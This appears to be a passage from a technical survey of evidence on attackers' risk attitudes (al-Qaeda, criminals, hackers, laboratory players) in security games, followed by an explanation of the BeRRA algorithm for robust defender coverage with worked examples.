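Phillips (2010), in *The Preferred Risk habitat of AL-QA`Ida Terrorists*, tried to infer al-Qaeda's attitude to risk from its choice of attack methods. He treated the number of people killed as the payoff of an attack and the variability of that number as its risk. Using a RAND Corporation database, he calculated the average number of deaths per incident for each method, and how widely the number varied, across all groups between 1998 and 2007. He then took al-Qaeda's 95 attacks in those years from the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. Of these, 73 per cent were bombings and 15 per cent armed assaults. Four were the attacks of 11 September 2001, classed as "unconventional" in the data.

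To measure this mix's overall riskiness, Phillips multiplied each method's share by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and added the results, which came to 4.3 deaths. For comparison, he invented 20 groups with the same shares but with the methods assigned at random, so one might carry out mostly kidnappings. The first ten averaged 16 deaths on the same measure and the second ten 22. The methods in al-Qaeda's mix were also more alike in riskiness, with about half the dispersion of the random mixes. He concluded that al-Qaeda mostly keeps to a "preferred risk habitat" but will sometimes leave it. His other prediction, that al-Qaeda would replace each method with one of similar risk, failed because the group moved from bombings to the September 11 attacks, and then to a mixture of bombing, kidnapping and assassination.

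A group can keep to a narrow range of methods without being cautious. One of the random mixes, made up of nearly three-quarters kidnappings, had slightly less dispersion than al-Qaeda's at four times the average risk. A group that uses bombs and guns because they are cheap and familiar would also pass the test, whatever its attitude to risk. The result also depends heavily on the four September 11 attacks, which account for almost half of al-Qaeda's 4.3 and for 87 per cent of its dispersion.

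Phillips's figures can also be put into the mean-variance model from the previous section, where k measures the dislike of variance. An attacker who cared only about the average number of deaths would choose unconventional attacks, which killed 16.8 people per incident, compared with 5.0 for bombings. But their variance was 2,492, compared with 4 for bombings, so even a slight dislike of variance would change the choice. The model ranks bombing first for every k between about 0.03 and 1.8, and an attacker at the top of that range dislikes variance nearly 70 times as much as one at the bottom. So even if al-Qaeda chose its methods in this way, its preference for bombing shows only that it was neither risk-neutral nor extremely cautious.

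The variances are doubtful because they seem to describe changes in the yearly average for all groups, which is much steadier than the result of any single attack. Al-Qaeda's bombings averaged 117.5 deaths each in 1998 and 4.25 in 2006, so a standard deviation of 2 greatly understates the risk its planners took.

Phillips (2013), in *The end of Al-qa´ida*, estimated the group's coefficient of relative risk aversion at 0.56. A coefficient of 0 means risk-neutral, and 1 means a logarithmic utility function, in which every doubling of the payoff adds the same amount of utility. An attacker whose coefficient is 0.56 at all payoffs would accept about 21 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a risk-neutral attacker would want 50. Phillips was studying which groups last, and argued that those with logarithmic utility keep their share of deaths inflicted, and with it their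 political influence, while others fade. He argued that al-Qaeda's coefficient was too low for it to last.

The estimate suggests moderate risk aversion, but a defender cannot use it directly in a security game. Relative risk aversion depends on where the payoff scale has its zero, and the power utility function usually paired with it is undefined for negative payoffs, such as the −1 for a foiled attack in the two-target example. The defender would first have to decide what level of deaths, publicity or support counts as zero for the group.

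In both estimates, Phillips assumes that a group values an attack by the number of people it kills. He considers alternatives such as lines of newspaper coverage, but defends using deaths because they are almost certainly the first thing the press reports. This may be reasonable for al-Qaeda, but other groups have had other aims. Phillips and Pohl (2014), in *Prospect theory and terrorist choice*, describe a 1977 hijacking that would count as a failure if measured by deaths, although it won the Japanese Red Army the release of prisoners and six million dollars.

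Deaths per incident also measure a different risk from the one in a security game, where the attacker gambles on whether a guard will be at the target. The number of deaths varies for many other reasons, such as a faulty bomb or a thin crowd, and a plot that the police stop early may never enter the database. A group could strongly dislike the risk of capture but care little whether a successful bomb kills five people or fifty.

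It also matters whether the data describe the people who plan attacks or the operatives who carry them out. If a guard stops an attack, the planner loses an operative and some money, while the operative loses his freedom or his life. A planner who expects to organise many attacks can absorb a failure more easily than an operative who will carry out only one. The relevant attitude in a security game is that of whoever chooses the target. In an organised group that is usually the planner, unless the operative can switch to an easier target on the day.

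This difficulty doesn't arise with lone attackers, whom Phillips and Pohl studied. They asked how an attacker whose choices fit prospect theory would rank eight methods of attack. They used RAND's records of deaths and injuries from 1968 to 2007 and assumed that the attacker compares the harm he causes with the harm a predecessor caused. If the predecessor harmed one person, assassination ranks first, because almost any outcome counts as a gain and people avoid risk over gains under prospect theory. If the predecessor harmed five, bombing ranks first and assassination drops to sixth or seventh. At still higher reference points, most outcomes count as losses, and the attacker takes more risk to avoid them.

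Some evidence suggests that terrorists think in terms of reference points. Phillips and Pohl quote a prison interview with Stefan Wisniewski, a member of Germany's Red Army Faction, who compared his group's 1977 kidnapping of an industrialist with an earlier kidnapping by a rival group. But they did not measure how heavily attackers weigh losses. They took those numbers from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments and left estimating them for terrorists to future research. Their ranking of attack types also depends on the assumed distribution of casualties. For an attacker with a very high reference point, one of their two distributions puts bombing and armed attacks at the top, while the other puts unconventional attacks and hostage-taking there. The ranking is a prediction from prospect theory, and the cases they match to it are too few and too loosely matched to test it.

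### Criminals

The case for risk-seeking criminals goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which treats an offence as a gamble. Suppose a crime pays g. With probability p the police catch the offender, who pays a fine f but keeps what he gained. His average utility is

p × u(g − f) + (1 − p) × u(g)

A 1 per cent rise in p lowers the offender's expected utility by 0.01 × p × (u(g) − u(g − f)). A 1 per cent rise in f lowers it by about 0.01 × p × f × u′(g − f), where u′ is the slope of the utility curve. The rise in p therefore hurts him more only if the average slope between g − f and g is greater than the slope at g − f, meaning the curve gets steeper as payoffs rise. The two changes are equally bad for a risk-neutral offender. An offender who responds more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity must therefore be risk-seeking.

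Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought offenders responded more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Jeffrey Grogger reached the same conclusion in 1991 from California arrest records. In an experiment Michael Block and Vernon Gerety published in 1995, prisoners reacted more to the probability of a penalty and students more to its size.

The evidence on certainty is fairly good, but Becker's inference from it depends on the offender keeping his gains when he is caught. Murat Mungan and Jonathan Klick pointed out in 2014 that if he forfeits them, even a risk-averse offender may respond more to certainty than to severity. This objection applies directly to security games, where a foiled attack earns the attacker nothing. In the two-target example, a risk-neutral attacker who faces a coverage of 0.4 at target 1 averages 0.2. Raising the coverage by a tenth,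 to 0.44, cuts his average to 0.12, while raising the penalty by a tenth, from −1 to −1.1, cuts it only to 0.16. The extra coverage lowers his average twice as much, although he has no taste for risk. With the one-parameter utility curve from the previous section, coverage matters more than the penalty until a reaches about 0.8, which is considerable risk aversion.

Mungan and Klick's second objection concerns prison sentences. Doubling a sentence from five years to ten adds years that are far in the future. Someone who gives each successive year 20 per cent less weight than the one before experiences the doubled sentence as only a third worse. He will seem indifferent to severity because he is impatient. Offenders can also be mistaken about the odds of punishment or unaware of a change in the law, and a longer sentence cannot deter someone who has not heard of it. *Perceptual Deterrence*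 (Tyler, 2024) reviews research on the risk of punishment as offenders perceive it.

Phillips describes an early test of Becker's approach, William Landes's 1978 study of the wave of hijackings in the United States in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Airports introduced metal detectors, air marshals began to fly, and by the mid-1970s the average sentence was about 40 years. Hijackings fell steeply. The fall supports the idea that hijackers respond to incentives, but it doesn't show their attitude to risk. Both the probability and the size of the penalty went up, so anyone who disliked prison would have been more reluctant to hijack an aircraft.

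A police force planning patrols can use the finding on certainty without settling the argument about risk. It has good reason to expect more coverage to deter thieves, but no good reason to assign them a convex utility function.

### Hackers

The newest evidence comes from studies of hackers. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up the ReSCIND programme to find ways to use attackers' psychological biases against them. *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists experiments ranging from two-day exercises with about 20 professionals each to a study of isolated decisions with 420 people.

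Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, describe three of the two-day exercises, which they ran between July 2024 and March 2025. The 61 participants had all passed a test of hacking skill. Each worked alone, trying to break into a simulated business network of 38 machines and steal data. Participants kept notes as they went and filled in psychological questionnaires, including a General Risk Propensity Scale with statements such as "Taking risks makes life more fun".

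To look for loss aversion, Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, had the language model GPT-4o read the participants' notes. It counted the steps each hacker took to keep access to machines he had already entered, such as altering an account so that he could return. Security specialists call these persistence techniques, and Hans and colleagues reasoned that a hacker who hated losing ground would use more of them. The average was about 14 per person. Hackers who described themselves as less willing to take risks used more, with a p-value of 0.045. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none exists, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.)

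This is weak support for the idea, because the statistical model as a whole, which also included skill level and two other questionnaire scores, had a p-value of 0.133. Those two scores measure how much a person's choices change when the same problem is described as a gain or as a loss. They are closer to loss aversion than to a general liking for risk, and neither predicted the number of persistence techniques. The paper reports a sample of 17 people, but its test statistics imply 19.

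Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, used the network's security alerts from the same project instead of the notes. They analysed 33 professionals, 17 on an ordinary network and 16 on one with planted psychological traps, and excluded 31 others because their data were incomplete or came from a round with a different design. They sorted 1,964 actions into 11 categories, and nearly three-quarters of the actions were reconnaissance. Self-rated risk propensity predicted two of the categories, gaining initial access and collecting data. Relative to reconnaissance, a participant one standard deviation above average in risk propensity did about three times as much of each as an average participant.

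Even these two links are fragile. The counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model allows for. This normally makes the standard errors too small and the tests too lenient, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests conservative. A common rough correction is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. The p-value for the stronger link then rises from 0.001 to about 0.09, and the combined test of risk propensity across all 11 categories is not significant. (Their result for a test of reflective thinking remains significant after the same correction.) The alerts also showed persistence techniques in only one of the 33 participants, although the notes had suggested about 14 per person. Network alerts can miss changes that a hacker makes inside a machine, so they neither confirm nor disprove the count from the notes.

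The researchers on this project also define a loss-averse hacker in three incompatible ways. For Hans and colleagues, he works hard to keep his access. In the computer model that Beltz and colleagues describe, he avoids actions that might expose him, including setting up persistence. Beltz and colleagues also planted a file as a trap. It offered login details, which were quick to try but might set off an alarm, and mentioned a slower, more reliable way in. They expected a loss-averse hacker to try the login details because the slow route would feel like lost time. Of the 17 participants who came across the file, 12 took the bait in some form. A hacker who secured his access carefully and ignored the file would be loss-averse by the first definition and the opposite by the other two.

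Participants whose network had the password file aimed more of their activity at the machine that held it. But such a file would interest most hackers, whatever their attitude to loss.

Tests that put hackers' own winnings at risk have found little loss aversion. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) gave students three hacking tasks in a row, worth 5, 10 and 20 dollars. After each success, a student could stop and keep the money or go on and risk all of it. None of the 17 students in the analysis stopped to protect their winnings. The researchers suggest that curiosity and the challenge mattered more to the students than the money, but also that the stakes may have been too small.

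The students' confidence may also explain the result. With 15 dollars in hand and 20 more on offer, a risk-neutral student should go on if he thinks his chance of success is above 43 per cent, while one who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains should go on only above 63 per cent. Students who had just solved two tasks in a row might well have been that confident, in which case we can't tell from their choices whether they were loss-averse.

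IARPA ran a hacking contest with 26 participants in March and April 2025. One challenge was designed to bring out loss aversion by describing the situation as a loss. IARPA's *ReSCIND Phase 1 CTF Dataset* (2025) reports that the participants as a group showed "limited susceptibility", though some psychological profiles were more susceptible than others. Most of the contest's hypotheses were either unsupported or could not be tested with so few people.

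The evidence on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, is even weaker. Carney and colleagues ran their ambiguity model on the hackers' actions, and in 15 per cent of cases it gave a probability above one half that the trait was present. The rival model of loss aversion never gave a probability above one half, although its average estimate was twice as high. No separate measurement of either trait exists to check these figures against, and the researchers had little data for setting the model's parameters. They want a new experiment in which a failed attempt on an unfamiliar system can get the hacker thrown off the network.

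Some papers assume an attitude to risk, and readers can mistake the assumption for a finding. In *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021) tested real malware on a small network with a camera and a router. They compared ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, with a keylogger, which records what the victim types. They assumed that ordinary cybercriminals seek risk and that patient, well-resourced groups avoid it, and set *a* in the one-parameter utility curve to −0.04 for the first and 0.04 for the second. With these values, the risk-averse attacker prefers ransomware only if a success is worth more than 64 times as much as a success with the keylogger. For the risk-seeking attacker, the ratio is about 16. The study measured detection rates, but no human attacker took part.

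Galinkin and colleagues also conclude that risk-seeking attackers gain more utility than risk-averse ones. For their aggressive ransomware, the utilities are 3.67 and 2.72 thousandths respectively. Both attackers run the same program and face the same odds of detection, so the difference comes entirely from converting the same payoff into utility with two different curves. Utilities from different curves have no common unit, so the two figures cannot be compared. The value of 0.04 has a substantial effect, even though it is much smaller than the values of 1 in the previous section, because payoffs here reach 64 and beyond. At 64, the risk-averse attacker's curve is only 8 per cent as steep as it is at zero.

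### Players in the laboratory

In laboratory games, researchers can set the payoffs and the odds, which they cannot do in real attacks. However, the attackers in these games are ordinary people playing for small sums.

In *An experimental analysis of risk effects in attacker‐defender games* (Holt, Sahu and Smith, 2022), pairs of people played a game in which the defender chose a high or low state of alert and the attacker chose whether to attack or wait. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, the attacker attacks just often enough to leave the defender indifferent between the two alert levels. That frequency depends on the defender's payoffs, so a change in the attacker's cost of attacking should not affect it, even if the players are risk-averse. But in the experiment, people attacked less when attacks cost more. The model that best explained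 their behaviour combined risk aversion with noise.

This study provides some of the better evidence for risk aversion in an attacking role, since the researchers knew the payoffs and could compare models with and without it. It also shows the problem with estimating risk aversion on its own, because a model without noise would treat the players' mistakes as part of their attitude to risk. However, the game was not a Stackelberg game.

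*Attacker Deterrence and Perceived Risk in a Stackelberg Security Game* (Ridinger, John and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to attack targets protected by a defender. The defender either picked one target at random and guarded it or guarded all the targets imperfectly. The two schemes offered the attacker the same expected payoff. Participants who saw only one scheme behaved the same way under either. Those who saw both preferred the fixed scheme, and differences in what they believed about their chances did not explain the preference.

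No utility function can easily explain this. Suppose there are two targets. A guard placed at one of them at random stops half of all attacks, and so do half-effective checkpoints at both. Attackers face the same two outcomes with the same probabilities either way, so they should be indifferent whatever their attitude to risk. Prospect theory also predicts indifference, since it distorts equal probabilities equally. The players must have cared about how the defender produced the odds, which every model in the previous section leaves out. This gives defenders some reason to be cautious about assuming that only coverage matters, at least where attackers can compare two kinds of protection side by side.

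In the metro experiment of Abbasi and colleagues, the 167 players underestimated coverage below about 13 per cent and overestimated it above that, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. By the estimates from one of the two best models, they responded to a coverage of 50 per cent as if it were 77 per cent. People like this would avoid a moderately guarded station and attack a lightly guarded one.

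Participants also gave gains more weight than losses. In the best-fitting model, losses were multiplied by 0.4 after a further adjustment for scale, compared with the usual 2.25. But a "loss" meant moving to a station with a smaller reward than the one before, and each unit of reward was worth one cent. The experiment helps show how people interpret patrol frequencies, but it is a poor guide to how burglars feel about prison because getting caught carried no penalty.

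### Which attitude to assume

The case for assuming risk aversion is strongest where one planner chooses the target, has few chances to attack, and would lose a great deal if the attack failed. An organised terrorist group with a single cell in place fits this description. Phillips's estimate for al-Qaeda and the laboratory games of Holt and colleagues support the assumption, and such a group has too few chances to average out its bad luck. The data are not precise enough to justify a single figure for the degree of risk aversion, such as 0.56, so a defender does better to allow for every concave utility curve, including the straight line.

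Risk seeking is plausible for an attacker who measures himself against a high benchmark, such as a lone attacker who wants to outdo a predecessor or a group that is losing support. This argument comes from prospect theory, and nobody has confirmed it by measuring real attackers. The defender can sensibly use it as a second test. After choosing a schedule on other grounds, she can work out which target a risk-seeking attacker would choose and what she would lose there. In the textbook game with four targets, she would have discovered the threat to target 4 this way. The finding that criminals respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity does not justify giving risk seeking a larger role in planning.

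Neither assumption has much support for thieves on a metro, or for hackers who can try again after a failure. These attackers make many attempts and lose little when one fails. If a thief attacks target 2 a hundred times at the equilibrium coverage, and capture is no worse for him than the −1 in the table, his average result per attempt will usually lie within about 0.15 of the expected 0.2. The variation that would frighten him in a single attempt mostly averages out. Noise, habit and misread probabilities probably explain more of his behaviour, and his repeated attempts give the defender enough data to estimate them. If capture would end his career, he is like the planner with one chance, and the defender should treat him as risk-averse.

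## Computing a defence when only the kind of risk attitude is known

A defender who knows only that her attacker does not seek risk has no single utility function to put into the linear programs. If she picks one plausible utility curve and it is slightly too straight, she can lose about 5 in the two-target example. Qian and colleagues decided against giving each curve a probability and maximising her average result, because defenders seldom have evidence for such probabilities and there are infinitely many curves to weigh. They looked instead for the coverage with the best worst case over all the curves. Their algorithm, BeRRA, finds it by solving a series of small linear problems.

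### The worst case over every curve

Take any coverage, and consider every attacker whose utility function u always rises, is concave, and gives a payoff of zero a utility of zero. A straight line counts as concave, so the risk-neutral attacker is one of them. Each attacker strikes the target with the highest average utility for him. If several targets tie, Qian and colleagues assume that he picks the one that is worst for the defender, which reverses the friendly rule in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The lowest average payoff that any of these attackers can leave her with is the guaranteed payoff of the coverage. The robust Stackelberg equilibrium is the coverage with the highest guaranteed payoff, so she solves

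maximise over c: the smallest D(k), over every allowed u and every target k that is best for the attacker under u

subject to the usual limits on coverage.

The curve u affects the defender only through the attacker's choice of target. Once she knows which targets some allowed attacker would choose, she can forget the curves. These targets form the possible attack set, written S(c) because it depends on the coverage, and the problem becomes

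maximise over c: the smallest D(i), over the targets i in S(c)

The maximin coverage solves the same problem with all the targets in place of S(c). The robust defender therefore never does worse than the maximin defender, and does better when she can save guard time at targets that no allowed attacker would choose.

The table gives the possible attack set and the guaranteed payoff for several ways of using one guard in the two-target example.

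| Coverage | Possible attack set | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | Target 1 | −6.7 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | Both targets | −5.6 |
| (0.49, 0.51) | Both targets | −4.61 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Target 2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | Target 2 | −0.2 |
| (0.85, 0.15) | Target 2 | −0.7 |

The guaranteed payoff climbs slowly as the guard moves towards target 1, jumps by about 4.5 at the even split, and then declines. The jump occurs because target 1 leaves the possible attack set at that point. A search that changes the coverage in small steps can detect almost no sign of such a jump in advance, which makes the problem much harder than with a risk-neutral attacker.

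### Replacing the curves with a few numbers

To find the possible attack set, the defender has to deal with infinitely many curves. Qian and colleagues reduce them to a short list of numbers, as the three slopes did for two targets. Write down all the attacker's payoffs in the game, add zero, and sort them into increasing order, θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θ_I. A game with n targets has at most 2n + 1 of these numbers. The slope of the utility function between two neighbours is

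sⱼ = (u(θⱼ₊₁) − u(θⱼ)) / (θⱼ₊₁ − θⱼ)

Qian and colleagues prove that a set of utilities at these points comes from an allowed curve exactly when u(0) = 0 and

s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_(I−1) ≥ ε

where ε is some fixed positive number. The proof is short. Any rising concave curve has positive slopes that never increase from left to right. In the other direction, if a list of utilities has such slopes, joining the points with straight lines produces a rising concave curve that passes through all of them. The size of ε makes no difference, because rescaling the utilities changes none of the attacker's choices.

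The conditions on the slopes are linear in the unknown utilities. If the coverage is fixed, the average utility of attacking a target is linear too, because the coverages are then known weights. Target i is therefore in the possible attack set if and only if some list of utilities meets the slope conditions and also satisfies, for every other target j,

cᵢ × u(a(i, covered)) + (1 − cᵢ) × u(a(i, uncovered)) ≥ cⱼ × u(a(j, covered)) + (1 − cⱼ) × u(a(j, uncovered))

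This is a linear feasibility problem, a linear program in which the computer looks for any solution instead of the best one. Standard software solves it quickly, and the defender solves one such problem for each target.

In the two-target example, target 1 passes the test when some allowed slopes satisfy

(c₂ − c₁) × (s₁ + s₂) ≥ (1 − c₂) × s₃

which is the earlier condition for preferring target 1, with ties now included. At the even split the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so target 1 fails.

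The positive ε matters at the even split because an attacker with s₃ = 0, who values payoffs of 1 and 2 equally, would be indifferent between the targets. If he chose target 1, the defender would average −4.5. Qian and colleagues exclude him by requiring the curve to rise strictly. A defender who worries about him can move to (0.501, 0.499), which lowers her guaranteed payoff by only 0.002.

Other researchers have used the worst case over a family of curves to help people whose own preferences are only partly known. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* allows every utility function that fits certain facts, such as that the person dislikes risk or prefers one lottery to another, and puts the resulting problems in a form a computer can solve. The unknown curve there measures how good each outcome is for the decision maker. In a security game it belongs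 to the attacker and determines only where he strikes, so a tiny change in coverage can produce a large change in the worst case.

This approach can be too cautious. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes this problem for large families of utility functions, and narrows the family to reduce it. In the two-target example, the defender loses little by being cautious, at most 0.2 with the even split.

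### One large program, and why it stalls

Qian and colleagues first tried to find the robust coverage with a single mixed-integer program, like the one that ERASER solves for a risk-neutral attacker. Each target again has a variable qᵢ that can only be 0 or 1, but it now equals 1 if the target is in the possible attack set, so several can equal 1 at once. The program maximises the guaranteed payoff v subject to

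v ≤ D(i) + (1 − qᵢ) × M

for every target. As in ERASER, M is so large that only the targets marked with a 1 limit v.

The program also needs conditions that stop it from marking targets wrongly, because if it could mark every target with a 0, v would be unbounded. To mark a target with a 1, the program has to find an allowed utility function that makes the target the attacker's best choice, so each target has its own list of unknown utilities, with the slope conditions above. To mark it with a 0, the program has to prove that no allowed utility function makes the target best, which a single example cannot do.

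Qian and colleagues use linear programming duality for the proof. For each curve, some target may beat target i by a certain margin, and the smallest of these margins over all the curves shows whether i is safe from attack. Duality turns the search for this smallest margin into a search for a largest one over a set of weights that add up to 1, which describe a lottery over the targets. Target i is outside the possible attack set if the program can find a lottery that every allowed attacker prefers to attacking i by a small margin fixed in advance. In the two-target example at the even split, the lottery picks target 2 every time and beats target 1 by half of s₃, which is at least half of ε.

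The conditions for marking a target with a 1 make the program hard to solve, because they multiply a target's coverage by the utility of a payoff there, and both are now unknown. Each target has its own utility curve, which the program must use to compare all n targets, so the number of these products grows with the square of n. Such products can give the program several separate peaks, and a solver that improves its answer step by step can stop at one that is not the highest.

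The 0-or-1 variables make this worse, because each pattern of marks leads to a different problem. In the two-target example, the defender can guarantee at most about −5.6 if the program marks only target 1, about −4.5 if it marks both, and 0 if it marks only target 2. A solver that settles on marking both targets never finds the even split. With 50 targets there are about a thousand trillion patterns. Qian and colleagues used KNITRO, a nonlinear solver that finds local peaks, and it took about a minute for two targets and 15 minutes for three.

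### Searching for the fewest guards

Both difficulties disappear if the coverage is fixed. The products become known numbers times unknown utilities, and the linear test shows which targets are in the possible attack set, so the program does not need the 0-or-1 variables. However, the defender cannot simply fix the coverage, because she is trying to find it.

BeRRA (Binary search based Robust algorithm against Risk-Averse attackers) gets round this by fixing a trial payoff r for the defender and finding the fewest guards that can guarantee it. It then raises r if m guards are enough and lowers r if they are not, to find the highest payoff that m guards can guarantee.

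BeRRA searches for the highest payoff the defender can guarantee. This payoff must lie between her worst payoff at any uncovered target and her best payoff at any covered one. BeRRA tests the midpoint of this range and discards half of the range each time, which is valid because a coverage that guarantees one payoff also guarantees any lower payoff. The search stops when the range is narrower than a tolerance chosen by the user, and the final coverage guarantees a payoff within that tolerance of the best possible.

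To find the fewest guards for a trial payoff, BeRRA first computes the maximin coverage for r, which gives the defender an average of r wherever the attacker strikes:

cᵢ = (r − d(i, uncovered)) / (d(i, covered) − d(i, uncovered))

If the formula gives a negative number, the target needs no guard and its coverage is 0. If it gives a number above 1, even a permanent guard cannot raise the defender's payoff there to r, and BeRRA sets the coverage to 1.

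BeRRA then runs the linear test on every target at this coverage. If a target in the possible attack set gives the defender less than r even when covered, no number of guards can guarantee r. That target has a permanent guard, yet some attacker prefers it to all the others. To make him attack elsewhere, the defender would have to reduce coverage on another target, and she would then average less than r from the attack there. A target that gives her less than r when covered does not prevent the guarantee if no allowed attacker would choose it.

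If r passes this check, BeRRA keeps the coverage of the targets in the possible attack set and lowers the coverage of the rest. It lowers each one as far as possible without making any allowed attacker want to strike there, and finds that point by another binary search, with the linear test at each step. The order in which it treats the targets doesn't matter. For every curve, the target that beats an unattractive one belongs to the possible attack set, and the coverage there no longer changes. (In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, this step gains her nothing, because the robust and maximin coverages are the same.)

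### Why the shortcut is valid

Qian and colleagues prove that, for any achievable r, the maximin coverage has the same possible attack set as the coverage that guarantees r with the fewest guards. That set is therefore the right one to use, even though the maximin coverage itself usually wastes guards. *Handling Attacker's Preference in Security Domains* (Qian, 2016) gives the supporting proofs in full.

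The proof first shows that the coverage that guarantees the defender r with the fewest guards never protects a target more than the maximin coverage does. Suppose it did protect some target more. The defender could lower the coverage there to the maximin level and still average at least r from an attack on that target. If the target was already in the possible attack set, this would make it more attractive to the attacker, so no other target could enter the set as a result. If it was outside the set, the change might bring it in, but she would still average at least r from an attack there. In either case she could guarantee r with fewer guards, which contradicts the assumption that the coverage used the fewest.

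The coverage that uses the fewest resources must also give each target in its own possible attack set at least the maximin level, because otherwise the defender would average less than r from an attack there. The two coverages are therefore equal at those targets.

Suppose the two possible attack sets differed. One way is for some target i to be in the set for the minimum-resource coverage but not in the set for the maximin coverage. Then some attacker prefers i to every other target under the minimum-resource coverage, but prefers another target, j, under the maximin coverage. Since i has the same coverage in both, it is equally attractive to him in both, so j must be more attractive under the maximin coverage. This means that the maximin coverage protects j less than the minimum-resource coverage does, which is impossible.

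The sets could also differ if i were in the possible attack set for the maximin coverage but not in the one for the minimum-resource coverage. Some attacker would then prefer i under the maximin coverage, but under the minimum-resource coverage he would prefer a target j in that coverage's possible attack set. Since j has the same protection under both, i must be less attractive under the minimum-resource coverage, which must therefore protect i more than the maximin coverage does. This is also impossible, so the two sets must be the same.

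The proof doesn't use the concavity of the attacker's utility function. Its only assumptions about the attacker are that extra coverage makes a target less attractive to him and that the coverage of one target doesn't affect the appeal of another. BeRRA therefore works for other families of attackers, as long as the computer can test which targets they might choose. The proof also assumes that the defender can lower the coverage of one target without changing the others, which she may not be able to do if one patrol protects several targets.

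### The search in the two-target example

To guarantee a payoff of 0 at both targets, the defender needs coverage of 10/11 on target 1 and 1/2 on target 2, or about 1.41 guards in total. At this coverage, no risk-averse attacker would choose target 1, so only target 2 is in the possible attack set. BeRRA keeps the coverage of target 2 at 1/2 and lowers the coverage of target 1.

Target 1 remains safe as long as its coverage is at least as high as target 2's. When the coverages are equal, the targets differ only in their prizes, so any attacker who prefers more to less chooses target 2, which has the larger one. Covering target 1 further only makes it less attractive. But if target 1 has even slightly less coverage than target 2, it offers a slightly better chance of success, and an attacker who cares enough about failure will accept the smaller prize to get that better chance.

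BeRRA can therefore lower the coverage of target 1 to 0.5, and guaranteeing a payoff of 0 takes coverage of 0.5 on both targets, or exactly one guard. A payoff of 0.1 takes coverage of 0.55 on both, or 1.1 guards, and a payoff of −0.2 takes 0.4 on both, or 0.8 of a guard. For any payoff r between −1 and 1, the defender needs 1 + r guards, so each extra tenth of a guard raises the guaranteed payoff by 0.1.

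The search begins with the range from −10 to 1. The table follows its first seven steps.

| Step | Trial payoff | Maximin coverage | Cheapest coverage | Guards needed | Is one guard enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | (0.500, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | −1.75 | (0.750, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | −0.375 | (0.875, 0.313) | (0.313, 0.313) | 0.625 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.313 | (0.938, 0.656) | (0.656, 0.656) | 1.313 | No |
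| 5 | −0.031 | (0.906, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.484) | 0.969 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.141 | (0.922, 0.570) | (0.570, 0.570) | 1.141 | No |
| 7 | 0.055 | (0.914, 0.527) | (0.527, 0.527) | 1.055 | No |

The defender can achieve the trial payoffs in the first two steps without any guards, because a risk-averse attacker who finds both targets unprotected takes the sure payoff of 2 at target 2, and the defender loses only 1. After seven steps, BeRRA has narrowed the answer to between −0.031 and 0.055. After 14 steps, it has found the answer to within 0.001. This takes about 170 linear problems if BeRRA also sets the coverage of target 1 to within 0.001.

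### A game with three targets

Qian's thesis works through one step of the search for a game with one guard and three targets, called A, B and C here.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 39 | −26 | −14 | 18 |
| Target B | 15 | −25 | −27 | 25 |
| Target C | 39 | −39 | −24 | 30 |

The range runs from −39 to 39, so the first trial payoff is 0. The maximin coverage for that payoff is 0.4 at A, 0.625 at B and 0.5 at C, which would take about 1.5 guards. The attacker's average payoff is then 5.2 at A, −7.5 at B and 3 at C. Target A has the highest average and the smallest gap between its two payoffs, so every risk-averse attacker chooses it.

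BeRRA keeps the coverage of A and lowers the coverage of B and C until any further reduction would make some possible attacker prefer one of them to A. The risk-neutral attacker reaches this point first, because the payoffs at B and C are more spread out and every other possible attacker dislikes spread. He becomes indifferent when his expected payoff at B and C is also 5.2, which happens at coverages of about 0.381 and 0.459. The defender still needs 1.24 guards in total, so one guard cannot guarantee a payoff of 0, and the search continues between −39 and 0.

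It ends at about −7.1, with coverages of roughly 0.29, 0.31 and 0.39. Apart from a tiny shift to break ties, this is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. A risk-neutral attacker is nearly indifferent among the three targets at this coverage, and the equilibrium's tie-breaking rule, which favours the defender, assumes that he attacks A, which risk-averse attackers also prefer. A defender who ignored risk aversion would therefore lose nothing in this game. The equilibrium coverage fails in the two-target example because the defender has the most to lose at the target with the narrower spread.

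### How much work the algorithm does

For each trial payoff, BeRRA tests every target once, and then tests each target outside the possible attack set again at every step of the search for its lowest safe coverage. With n targets, a tolerance of ε for the payoff and δ for the coverages, the number of linear problems is at most proportional to

n × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ)

Suppose there are 50 targets, the defender's payoffs span a range of 80, and both tolerances are 0.01. The search tries 13 payoffs. For each one it solves 50 linear problems to find the possible attack set and at most about 340 more to lower the coverages, or about 5,100 in total. Each linear problem has at most 101 unknown utilities. Doubling the number of targets doubles the number of linear problems and makes each one larger, whereas it squares the number of patterns that the mixed-integer program has to consider. Making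 either tolerance ten times smaller adds three or four steps to the search that uses it.

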